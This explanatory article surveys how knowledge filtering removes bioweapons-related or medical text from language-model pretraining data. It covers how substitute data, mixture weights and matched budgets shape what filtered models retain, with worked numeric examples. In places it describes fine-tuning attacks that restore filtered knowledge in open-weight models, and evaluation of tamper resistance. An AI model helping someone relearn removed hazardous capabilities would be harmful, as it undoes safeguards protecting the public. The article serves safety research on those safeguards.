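# How substitute data shapes what knowledge-filtered language models retain and lose

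## What knowledge filtering removes and how its effects are measured

Knowledge filtering removes text about a chosen subject from a language model's training data so that the model does not learn the subject. Developers use it mainly for knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It is particularly appealing for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further, because a little further training tends to remove safeguards added after the original training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, and lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the dataset as difficulties.

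If a developer plans to train on a set amount of text, other text must replace what was filtered out, and this substitute data may affect what the trained model knows.

### Training on tokens

A language model works by prediction. Software first splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The long first stage of this process is pretraining. Researchers track it by the loss, the model's average prediction error, which they usually measure on held-out text that the model did not train on. For a text of N tokens,

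loss = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token N)],

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. At one in ten, the loss is 2.30. Lower is better.

Developers usually fix the length of a training run in advance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used about 20 tokens per parameter, so their largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, trained on roughly 20 billion tokens. An epoch is one full pass over a set of training data. The mixture weight of a source or subject is its share of the training tokens, and upsampling a source means giving it a larger share than it has in the raw data.

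Many developers upsample most heavily in a short final stage of training called annealing, or midtraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then annealed them on another 50 billion tokens. Half of the annealing mixture was web pages, 23% was scientific papers, 17% was question-and-instruction examples, and 7% was Wikipedia.

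### A filter, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep their models from learning biology relevant to biological weapons. Their filter is a good example because they published its parts. They first built a keyword list by having a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target subject and then check that each term was relevant. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers were in papers on the target subject, which left 6,178 terms.

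A plain text search then checked every document for the listed terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training data. The simpler version of the filter removed all the others. The fuller version passed them to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents to score how likely a piece of text is to concern the target. The filter removed a document if any chunk of it scored above a threshold set by the developer. A threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5% of the annealing documents, while a threshold of 0.5 removed only about 2%.

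The precision of such a filter is the share of removed documents that concern the target, and its recall is the share of target documents that it removes. Target documents that it misses are false negatives. On a test set that included web pages, the keyword list alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. For every 1,000 documents about the target, the list would flag 980, miss 20, and also flag about 1,250 harmless documents. These figures do not carry over directly to real training data, which has far less target text and far more text with no scientific vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the training data because labelling enough documents would have been too hard.

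Samples of the text that the fuller version of the filter removed included a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news item on oil prices and the Omicron variant, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering.

### Why neighbouring subjects go too

Basketball is an unusual case, because most of the harmless text at risk is much closer to the target. If medicine is the target knowledge, the subject that the filter should remove, then biology is adjacent knowledge, harmless but closely related, and history is general knowledge, far from the target. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, and Glarou and Jaggi followed them.

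A classifier scores how closely a text resembles the target subject. If the target is medicine, a page of biology scores far higher than a page of history, because biology and medicine share vocabulary. A random sample from O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list includes "bioinformatics", "t4 dna ligase" and "taq dna polymerase", which are everyday terms in molecular biology. Lowering the threshold to catch the last medical documents therefore removes more biology too. Even a perfect classifier would not solve the problem, because one document can belong to both subjects. An article on insulin may explain how hormones signal to cells and also how doctors treat diabetes, and a filter that works on whole documents cannot separate the two.

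Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token to judge whether it is medical, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. They then treated the medical tokens in one of two ways. Under loss masking, the model still has the medical tokens as context, but its errors in predicting them do not change its parameters. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word. Masking keeps the sentence readable, but the model may still learn something about medical terms by using them as context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

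Token filtering can also remove knowledge that document filters miss. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from stray phrases in English pages. But single tokens are harder to label. On held-out web text, Rathi and Radford's document classifier reached an F1 score (an average of precision and recall that is weighted toward the lower of the two) of 0.94, and their token classifier reached 0.89. The two scores come from different tasks, so they are weak evidence of which classifier makes the better filter.

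### Why a fixed budget needs substitute data

The simpler version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 42 billion of the 500 billion tokens. The true figure is probably higher, because longer documents are more likely to contain two listed terms. A single pass through the remaining documents would have given the filtered model less training than the unfiltered one, so a lower score could have come from either the missing subject or the missing training. Researchers usually avoid this problem with a matched budget, training both models on the same number of tokens or steps. O'Brien and colleagues matched theirs by training for slightly more than one epoch.

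Token filtering also reduces the amount of text the model learns to predict, unless the developer adds more. The reduction is less visible because masked tokens keep their places in the training run, even though the model isn't trained to predict them.

Under a matched budget, the mix of training data depends on what replaces the removed text as well as on the filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that medicine makes up 10% of a corpus, biology 5% and history 5%, and that a filter removes all of the medicine, two fifths of the biology and nothing else. Of every 100 tokens, 88 remain. If the developer fills the gap by scaling up all the remaining text in proportion, history rises from 5% to 5.7% of training while biology falls to 3.4%. If the developer fills it with biology alone, biology rises to 15%. Models trained on these two mixes may differ in what they know about biology, and perhaps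 about medicine, even though the filter is the same.

### Tests of what a model knows

The most direct measure is the loss on text from each subject. Rathi and Radford used articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, for the target knowledge, articles from bioRxiv, a server for biology papers, for adjacent knowledge, and papers from arXiv and PhilPapers for the rest. Loss can show small changes even in models too weak to pass an exam. But because it is an average, a high loss could come from a few tokens that the model predicts very badly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, checked for this by plotting the loss on each token. Rathi and Radford add that this measure favors loss masking, which acts directly on the loss, so they also gave their largest models exam questions.

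WMDP-Bio is the standard test of hazardous biology knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) could not publish questions about how to make a weapon, so for *The WMDP Benchmark* they had experts write questions on precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 four-option questions, so blind guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together.

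The benchmark comes with a set of papers on the hazardous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from those papers. This overlap probably makes their filter look better on this test than it would on an independent one. However, the papers do not cover everything on the test. *SHRED* (2026) reports that 93% of the correct answers in WMDP-Bio share at least one long word with the papers, but a shared word is weak evidence that the papers would help a model answer the question. In the cybersecurity part of the benchmark, a close look at five such matches found only one where the supplied text would have helped. A model may well learn some answers from text that the filter misses.

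A worse flaw of multiple-choice scores is that they can rise without any new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They then showed three language models the options without the questions, and each model got at least half right. All three chose the correct answer to 405 questions. The unfiltered model scored 73% on those 405 questions and 43% on the remaining 868, which they kept as a more robust version of the test.

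That version may be a little too strict. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchMarker* that a model that succeeds from the options alone may have cheated by spotting the odd one out, or it may have inferred the question and answered it properly.

Further training can teach such habits too. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared accuracy on 28 of the cybersecurity questions before and after an attempt to restore a model's removed knowledge. The longest option was correct for 52% of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, against 14% of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with part of the apparent recovery being better guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice practice documents, which they had screened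 with the keyword list. Both models gained about two percentage points on the sturdier test, which seems more likely to reflect practice or chance than new knowledge of biology.

In a cloze test, the model sees only the question, not the answer options. The researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the text of each possible answer, adjusted for length. WMDP-Bio has 1,076 questions that still make sense without the options.

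Most studies measure harmless knowledge with MMLU, an exam introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) that covers 57 subjects from mathematics to history. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology to measure adjacent knowledge. They measured general knowledge with the 53 subjects that remained after also excluding virology and medical genetics. Those 53 still include anatomy and clinical knowledge, which Rathi and Radford count as target knowledge in their own experiments, so the general measure is closer to biology than its name suggests.

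The biology part is also small, with 310 high-school and 144 college questions (*When Benchmarks are Targets*, 2024). If a model gets about half of these 454 questions right, the standard error of its score is 2.3 percentage points, so a loss of two or three points in biology could easily be noise.

The same subject can sit on different sides of the line in different studies:

| Study | Target | Adjacent | General |
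|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | High-school and college biology | Other MMLU subjects, common sense, reading |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | Culture, geography, history and society |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Biology | arXiv and philosophy papers, other MMLU subjects |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Biology | Remaining web text, arXiv and philosophy papers, other MMLU subjects |

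### Fine-tuning as a test of durability

All of these tests measure the model immediately after training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, that is, train it further on text they choose, including text about the target. Researchers imitate this attack to see how durable the removal is.

Glarou and Jaggi measured relearning by fine-tuning each model on PubMed articles and counting the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's PubMed loss, using the settings that got each model there fastest. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained every model on the same amount of data, up to 305 million tokens of papers on the target topic, and tracked its WMDP-Bio score during training. The number of tokens needed to reach a set level and the score after a fixed number of tokens can't easily be converted into each other.

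Slow relearning does not prove that knowledge is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a change to a model's attention weights that slows later fine-tuning without changing the model's outputs.

Researchers can use these measures to study three questions about substitute data. The first is whether a model also loses adjacent knowledge, such as biology when medical text is removed, and whether the right substitute can prevent that. The second is how selective the removal is, meaning how much target knowledge the model loses for a given loss of adjacent and general knowledge, when the substitute may itself teach some of the target. The third is how fast the model relearns the target once someone supplies the missing text. Most experiments so far have varied the filter rather than the substitute, so the answer to each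 question rests partly on inference from work on data mixtures in general.

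## Ways to fill the space left by removed text

After filtering a corpus, a developer can shorten the training run or keep it at full length and fill the gap with something else. Researchers have handled the gap in six main ways, which differ in how much harmless text the model reads and what kind. The choice therefore affects what a comparison with an unfiltered model can show.

### The options

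The simplest option is to train on less data. Shilov and colleagues did this in an experiment with short children's stories in English and Spanish, where the goal was to remove knowledge of Spanish. Their filtered models made one pass over whatever text the filter left. The English stories had 466 million tokens and the Spanish translations had 718 million, so a perfect filter cut the training data by 61%. The filtered model still trained on every English story once, but it took far fewer training steps and had less training on any skill that carries over between the languages.

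A developer can also make more than one pass over the remaining text, as O'Brien and colleagues did in pretraining. Filtering removed roughly 42 billion of the 500 billion tokens, so training took about 1.09 passes over the rest, and the model read about one document in eleven twice. Repetition needs no new data, but the model may learn less from a second reading than from the first. O'Brien and colleagues could probably have used new documents instead, since their annealing mixture included web pages from the same source that the model had not yet seen.

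In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered a larger pool of documents to remove knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then built from it a dataset with as many examples as the unfiltered one. The fresh documents that replace removed text must pass the same filter, or they would bring target text back. They therefore have roughly the same mix of subjects as the rest of the filtered corpus, including its shortage of adjacent text. If the filter removes a share r of the text, the pool must be 1/(1 − r) times the size of the training run, and the amount of text on every surviving subject grows by the same factor.

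That factor is close to one for most filters, but not for the chess experiments that Marosi and Antal (2026) describe in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained language models on chess games, written as lists of moves, and withheld the skill of getting out of check. One of their filters discarded games that contain a check and took further games from the same stream. They give the density of in-check moves that remains, relative to the unfiltered stream, as

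density = (1 − γ) / [0.058 + 0.942 × (1 − γ)],

where γ is the filter's recall. The constants imply that about 94% of the games contain a check. A filter that catches 90% of those games lowers the density only to 66%, because most of the replacements are themselves games with a check that the filter missed. To bring the density down to 10%, the filter would have to catch 99.4% of them. The problem almost disappears when the target is rare. If 2% of documents concern the target, the same calculation shows that a filter with a recall of 90% leaves 10.2% of the original density.

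In one version of their annealing stage, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap with text close to the target. Their keyword list flagged 9.4% of the annealing documents. The classifier rejected just over half of these (5.0% of all documents) and approved the rest (4.4%). The researchers then replaced the rejected documents with more documents of the approved kind, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. If they did this one for one, approved documents went from 4.4% of the mixture to 9.4%. Each of these documents contains at least two terms from the keyword list, so they are good candidates for preserving the model's knowledge of biology, but they may also teach it some of the target knowledge.

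Token filtering leaves the gap in place, because the placeholders and masked tokens that Rathi and Radford used still take up positions in the training run. Marosi and Antal used a form of loss masking they call target thinning, and averaged the loss over the remaining predictions. In-check moves are 7.1% of the tokens in their chess data, so dropping them all from the loss gives each remaining prediction about 8% more weight in the average, but the model gets no new text.

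The last option is rewritten text. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding papers on the target subject that a language model had rewritten to include false information.

### What each study did

Several of the studies used different rules in different experiments. The last column of the table lists what the researchers held equal when comparing filtered and unfiltered models.

| Experiment | Removed | In its place | Held equal |
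|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, keyword list alone | 8.4% of pretraining documents, 9.4% of annealing documents | Slightly more than one pass over the rest | Tokens (550 billion in all) |
| O'Brien and colleagues, annealing with the classifier | 5.0% of annealing documents | Flagged documents that the classifier approved | Tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | Documents above a harmfulness threshold | Documents from a larger pool | Number of examples |
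| Rathi and Radford, document filter | 18% of documents | Not stated | Training compute |
| Rathi and Radford, token filter | Medical tokens (3% to 50% of all tokens in one set of runs) | A placeholder, or the same token without its loss | Training compute |
| Shilov and colleagues, Wikipedia | Biology articles (3.7% of tokens); a stricter filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment | Remaining articles | Training steps |
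| Shilov and colleagues, stories | Spanish stories (up to 61% of tokens) | Nothing | Number of passes (one) |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 20% of tokens | Remaining documents | Training steps |
| Marosi and Antal, game filter | Chess games that contain a check | Further games from the stream | Loss on moves before the first check |
| Marosi and Antal, target thinning | The loss on some or all in-check moves | The same moves without their loss | Loss on all other moves |

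Rathi and Radford's document filter is the least certain entry. They trained models of each size for the number of tokens that makes the best use of compute, which in their setup is about 20 per parameter, or 36 billion for their largest model. They do not specify whether the document-filtered models got that many tokens before or after filtering. Their source, a collection of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu, is far larger than 36 billion tokens, so they could easily have replaced the removed documents. If they did, token filtering gave better results even though its models learned to predict less text than the document-filtered ones. Otherwise, both kinds of model trained on less, and the comparison is closer to even.

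"Equal steps on the remaining data" can also mean new text or repeated text, depending on the size of the corpus. Shilov and colleagues list 9,689 steps of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or 5.1 billion positions for a Wikipedia corpus of 3.7 billion tokens. Unless more than a quarter of those positions were padding, even the unfiltered model was trained on some articles twice, and the filtered models repeated slightly more. Glarou and Jaggi trained on FineWeb-Edu, which is large enough that a run of 20 billion tokens could avoid repetition.

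Chen and colleagues' rule is ambiguous about what counts as an example. If an example is a whole document, equal numbers of examples may not contain equal numbers of tokens, so a filter that tends to remove long documents would leave the filtered model with slightly less training text.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of these rules. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 units of text, of which 20 concern the target, 60 are adjacent and 920 are general. A filter removes all 20 target units and 25 of the adjacent ones. Its precision is 20/45, or 44%, the same as that of O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list on their test set. The filter leaves a gap of 45 units, more than half of which held harmless text.

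| Rule | Target | Adjacent | General | Units the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20 | 60 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Train on less | 0 | 35 | 920 | 955 |
| Mask the removed text in place | 0 | 35 | 920 | 955, in a run of 1,000 |
| Refill in proportion | 0 | 36.6 | 963.4 | 1,000 |
| Restore the old adjacent share | 0 | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Refill with adjacent text alone | 0 | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

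Refilling in proportion multiplies everything that survived by 1,000/955, or 1.047. Adjacent text rises from 35 units to 36.6, which is still 39% below its level before filtering. Of the 45 free units, more than 43 go to general text. This happens by default when a developer trains on a filtered corpus for the usual number of steps, whether the extra text is new or repeated. Most of the loss of adjacent text comes from the filter's false positives. If the filter had removed only the 20 target units, a proportional refill would have left 61.2 units of adjacent text, slightly more than before filtering.

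To restore adjacent text to its old share, the developer has to give it 25 of the 45 free units. The other 20 units, which the target text used to fill, can go to general text.

Giving all 45 units to adjacent text raises it to 80 units, which is a third more than it had before filtering and equal to the original total for target and adjacent text. O'Brien and colleagues' annealing mixture resembles this case, since documents with listed terms kept roughly their old share after the classifier had rejected half of them.

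Filling the space with adjacent text is difficult because only 35 units of it survived the filter. Without fresh text, the developer would have to go through those units 2.3 times to fill 80 units, or 1.7 times to fill 60. To use fresh text instead, the developer would need a larger corpus. Each 1,000 units of raw text yield 35 adjacent units that pass the filter, so 80 units take about 2,290 units of raw text and 60 take about 1,710, compared with only 1,047 for a proportional refill.

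The surviving adjacent units are also unrepresentative of the original 60, because the filter removed the 25 that most resembled the target. If the target is dangerous virology, the missing text may be mostly about harmless viruses and immune cells, and the surviving text mostly about plants and animal behaviour. Doubling the botany text would restore the number of units but not the lost subjects. A substitute that passes the same filter will tend to lack the same subjects, which is a reason to use a second, more careful check to approve borderline documents.

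### What "filtering did no harm" means

Suppose a filtered model and an unfiltered one get the same score on general knowledge. Under a proportional refill, the filtered model in the example trained on 43 more units of general text than the unfiltered one. The removed text may have been useless for general knowledge, or it may have been useful and the extra text made up for it. If the filtered model had trained on less text instead, an equal score would be stronger evidence that the removed text did not matter, because nothing had replaced it. A lower score, though, could come from the shorter training alone.

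The two effects can be written separately. For any measure of performance,

refilled − unfiltered = (shortened − unfiltered) + (refilled − shortened),

where "shortened" is a model trained on the filtered text with no refill. The first bracket is the effect of losing the text, and the second is the effect of the substitute. Comparing a refilled model with an unfiltered one gives only the sum. To separate the parts, researchers would have to train the shortened model as well, and ideally another model with 45 random units removed, to show how much of the first bracket is just less training. None of these six studies reports the full set.

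Marosi and Antal tested target thinning against a random control. When they kept only 10% of the in-check moves in the loss, a chess model had to make more progress on the rest of the game before it reached a set level of skill at escaping check. Removing the same number of predictions at random did not cause this delay, so it came from which predictions were removed rather than how many.

There is fairly direct evidence that refilling matters. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, both filtered models ended with a lower loss on general knowledge than the unfiltered model, which the researchers attribute to the training steps that moved from biology to other subjects. They also tested an alternative to filtering that steers biology into a few of the model's parameters and deletes them after training. This harmed general knowledge as much as training an unfiltered model with about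 5% less compute would. Removing biology articles and refilling gives the other subjects 3.8% more training, so the benefit of the refill may be nearly as large as the harm they were trying to measure.

Glarou and Jaggi report results for both kinds of rule. Their document filter removed 20% of tokens, and because they kept the number of training steps the same, the remaining kinds of text got 25% more training. Loss on general web text fell by 0.02 to 0.03 compared with the unfiltered model. When they instead used token filtering, they hid 15% to 20% of tokens and added no other text to replace them, and the loss rose by 0.02 to 0.06. This difference is what we would expect from the budget rules, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The placeholders for hidden tokens also break up the sentences around them, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the amount of token filtering to match another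 method's general loss.

The general text in that comparison consists of documents that passed the document filter. This particularly favors the refilled model, which trained on more text of that kind. A test that included harmless documents the filter removed would favor it less. At the cutoff Glarou and Jaggi used, more than half of the removed documents were harmless.

Chen and colleagues' main result also depends on the refill. At their chosen threshold, they found no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless abilities. Since they had replaced the removed examples, a developer who pays for a training run of the same size and has enough spare data should get a model that is about as useful as an unfiltered one. A developer with no spare data can't assume the same result. Keeping the number of tokens equal is the right rule for a developer deciding whether to filter, who first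 needs to know how useful the filtered model will be, but the result does not mean that the removed documents were worthless.

Marosi and Antal compare a filtered and an unfiltered model at equal loss, the points where both predict the rest of the text equally well, however long each took to get there. This removes most of the budget problem from measurements of the target skill. But it can't show whether filtering harmed general ability, because the method matches the models on general ability first, so a filter that doubled the training needed to reach that loss could look harmless.

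The choice of rule matters most when the filter removes a lot. In their experiments on web text, Marosi and Antal filtered out astronomy, the programming language Rust, and Chinese, which together made up 0.9% of the tokens. If a filter removed only those documents, a full refill would give every other subject less than 1% more training, and the different rules would lead to nearly the same result. Text about biological weapons is probably rarer still, but O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list removed 8.4% of documents. The size of the gap and the amount of uncertainty about what filled it therefore depend mostly on the filter's false positives.

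## How mixture weights and upsampling change what a model learns

Changing one subject's share of the training data can alter the model's loss on every subject, including those the filter left alone. Researchers have measured these effects, mostly to find the mixture that gives the best model, but none of them started from a filtered corpus.

### The data mixing law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a formula that predicts the loss on each subject from the shares of all of them. They began with two sources, computer code and general web pages, and trained small models on five mixtures in which code made up between 25% and 75%. Once they had subtracted a constant from the loss on each source, the logarithm of what remained fell in a straight line as that source's share rose. For m subjects they settled on

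loss on subject i = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₘrₘ).

Here rⱼ is the share of training text from subject j, so the shares add up to 1. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and kᵢ is a positive number that sets the scale of the rest. The coefficient tᵢⱼ describes how text on subject j affects the loss on subject i, and is called a cross-term when i and j are different subjects. All these numbers apply to one model size and one length of training.

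To test the formula, Ye and colleagues added books as a third source and trained models on 32 mixtures. They fitted the formula to 24 of them and predicted the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed range would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10.

Only the differences between the coefficients for subject i affect its predicted loss. Because the shares add up to 1, adding the same number to every coefficient for subject i and shrinking kᵢ to match leaves all the predictions unchanged. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) drops kᵢ from its version of the formula for this reason. So Ye and colleagues simplify a little too much when they interpret a negative tᵢⱼ as a sign that text on subject j helps with subject i, and a positive one as a sign that it hurts. If a developer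 moves a share d of training from subject a to subject b, the exponent for subject i changes by d × (tᵢb − tᵢa). Adding text that helps a subject can therefore still raise its loss if it displaces text that helps more.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a model trains only on biology and history, with c = 2 and k = 1.5 for both. In the biology loss, the coefficient is −2 for biology text and −0.2 for history text. In the history loss, the coefficient is −1 for history text, and the table includes two values for biology text.

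| Loss on | Biology 10%, history 90% | Biology 20%, history 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.03 | 2.86 |
| History, if biology text hurts it (+0.3) | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| History, if biology text helps it (−0.8) | 2.56 | 2.57 |

In the last row, biology text is almost as useful for history as history text is, so the exchange barely raises the loss on history. With a coefficient below −1, that loss would have fallen.

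Ye and colleagues estimated coefficients for five broad categories of text, namely academic writing, internet pages, prose, dialogue, and symbolic text such as code and mathematics. Most pairs barely affected each other, but training on dialogue helped the model with internet pages, and training on symbolic text made it worse at prose. These categories are far broader than biology or medicine, and the researchers did not try finer ones because some had too few tokens. Biology and medicine share vocabulary and facts, so their cross-terms are probably larger than most of those measured for the five categories. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly assumes that subjects share basic skills and differ in specialised ones, and it attributes part of the cross-effects to competition for the model's limited capacity.

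The exponential form has an advantage for filtering because it predicts a finite loss even when a source's share is zero. BiMix, a rival formula, models the loss on a source as proportional to a negative power of that source's share, so the predicted loss becomes infinite when the source is removed. But a model that has never read a medical article can still predict much of one from its general knowledge of English. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws for this reason.

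### Methods for choosing a mixture

DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023, was an early automatic method for choosing mixture weights. It first trains a small reference model on a default mixture. It then trains a second small model and adjusts the mixture during training, raising the weight of any source on which the second model does worse than the reference. The average of those weights becomes the mixture for the full-size model. Comparing the two models avoids giving extra weight to text that is merely hard to predict, since both models do badly on it.

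*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of mixture as a regression problem. It trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a predictor of performance to the results, and uses that predictor to search for the best mixture. In the paper's main setting, this took 512 small runs for 17 sources. DoReMi needs only a couple of small runs, but RegMix can show how performance varies over the whole range of mixtures.

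Ye and colleagues used their formula in a similar way. They trained models with 70 million to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures and used the results to choose a mixture for a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. That model matched the default mixture's final performance after 73% of the steps. The default would have needed an estimated 48% more training to match the model's own final performance. The model also had a lower loss than models trained on DoReMi's mixtures, but the comparison favors their method because they chose their mixture to do well on the test collection, while a DoReMi mixture is made without using the test data.

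The best mixture depends heavily on the test. *Chameleon* (2025) compared its own weights with those of Ye and colleagues by training models with 684 million parameters on a different dataset and measuring their perplexity, a form of prediction error in which lower is better. Ye and colleagues' weights gave a better score on scientific papers (7.55 against 8.31) and code (4.01 against 4.20), but a worse one on books (45.1 against 39.2) and on both collections of web pages. These results show how a mixture that is best for one set of tests can leave a model weaker on other subjects. They don't show that Ye and colleagues' method is worse, since the weights had been tuned for another collection.

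Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, combined several of these ideas to train models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters at the Allen Institute for AI. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train many models with 30 million parameters for 3 billion tokens each, on random mixtures centred on the natural one, in which each source has a share proportional to its size. They ran about five times as many models as there were sources.
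2. For each test, fit a formula that predicts the score from the mixture weights.
3. Find the mixture with the best predicted average, while limiting how often any source repeats.

The procedure gave much more weight to science, mathematics, technology and software when applied to 24 topics of web text. The researchers tested the resulting mixture on models with 1 billion parameters, measuring the loss on correct answers in bits per byte. The loss fell by an average of 0.056 across 54 tasks, and by 0.209 on the task that improved most. It rose on 13 tasks, by at most 0.035. When the researchers emphasized question answering, mathematics or coding in the tests, the procedure produced mixtures that favored those abilities.

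*Olmix* describes the method in detail. Chen, Murray and colleagues compared six ways of choosing a mixture from the small runs, and a version of Ye and colleagues' formula gave the best average performance. They then simulated five changes to a training corpus in which developers added, removed, split and revised sources. The best mixture for the final 64 sources reached the natural mixture's final score in about a third of the training steps.

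Removing a source is close to what a knowledge filter does. Chen, Murray and colleagues suggest keeping the ratios among the remaining sources, which amounts to a proportional refill. This avoids new small training runs, but the old ratios may no longer be the best.

Their analysis of the mixing law suggests that keeping old ratios does the most harm when those ratios are far from the new optimum and when the changed and unchanged sources strongly affect the same tests. They checked this mainly by adding sources. After they added a large collection of code to 24 web topics, only the software development topic had a clearly wrong weight, and recomputing that weight improved the model. By analogy, a developer who removes medical text should probably reconsider the weight of biology, but could keep the weights of history and law unchanged.

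### Transfer from small models to large ones

All of these methods use small models to choose a mixture for a large one. According to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), RegMix's main assumption is that if one mixture beats another in a small model, it will usually do so in a large one too. Chen, Murray and colleagues tested this by training small models and models with 1 billion parameters on the same mixtures. Small models with at least 15 million parameters ranked the mixtures much as the large ones did, with a correlation of about 0.89 or higher. With 1 million parameters, the size given for RegMix, the correlation was only 0.73. However, the researchers found that the "1M" model in RegMix's public code has closer to 15 million parameters, which may explain why it worked.

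Despite the correlation of 0.89, the mixture with the best predicted score did not perform best when Chen, Murray and colleagues trained the larger models. They got better results by adding a penalty that kept the mixture closer to the natural one.

Ye and colleagues warn that the ranking of mixtures can change with model size and training length. They therefore fit curves to predict each mixture's performance at full scale before using the mixing law to choose among them. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, include model size and the number of tokens in the formula itself. The simpler of their two formulas does not solve the problem because, as the survey points out, it implies that the ranking stays the same at every scale.

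Papers on newer methods report further gains. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) tested its mixtures on models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for any one token, and found higher benchmark accuracy than with earlier methods. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* reports lower perplexity than Ye and colleagues' law, RegMix, BiMix and Shukor and colleagues' simpler formula in all four settings it tested. But almost every new method beats its predecessors in the paper that introduces it. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared existing methods, found inconsistent results, and traced these to inaccurate estimates of how each share affects the loss. A predicted best mixture is a good candidate for a larger test run, which is still needed to confirm it.

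### Raising a share late in training

Ettinger and colleagues pretrained their models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained them on another 100 billion, less than 2% of the total. The midtraining mixture was about 19% mathematics, 20% code, 14% questions and answers, and 28% web pages. Most of the rest was worked reasoning, instructions and scientific papers.

To choose these sources, they ran many short tests. In a typical test, they trained a partly finished model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source and 5 billion tokens of web pages, and compared it with the same model trained on 10 billion tokens of web pages. Online discussions rewritten as multiple-choice questions raised the MMLU score from 55.6% to 58.8%, but lowered the score on a school mathematics test from 22.4% to 21.2%. Worked reasoning raised the mathematics score from 18.4% to 26.8% and a coding score from 7.9%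 to 19.5%, but lowered the MMLU score from 55.2% to 53.7%. The smaller changes could be noise.

They also tried two deliberately lopsided mixtures for the full 100 billion tokens:

| Midtraining mixture | Science, multiple choice | Other subjects, multiple choice | Written answers | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More web pages, questions and instructions; no mathematics, code or reasoning | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
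| More mathematics, code and reasoning; no questions or instructions | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mixture | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

Dropping mathematics, code and reasoning data cut the mathematics score by more than half. The replacement text brought almost no benefit because the final mixture already contained plenty of it. If adjacent text behaves the same way, adding more would help most when the filter had removed much of it, and might do little otherwise.

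Part of each gain may come from practice with the test format. Some of the mathematics text was new problems modelled on a benchmark's training examples, and some of the question-and-answer text was multiple-choice.

A mixture that works well in pretraining may also be of little use in later training. Ettinger and colleagues tried their optimised balance of web topics in midtraining, found no improvement over the natural balance, and dropped it.

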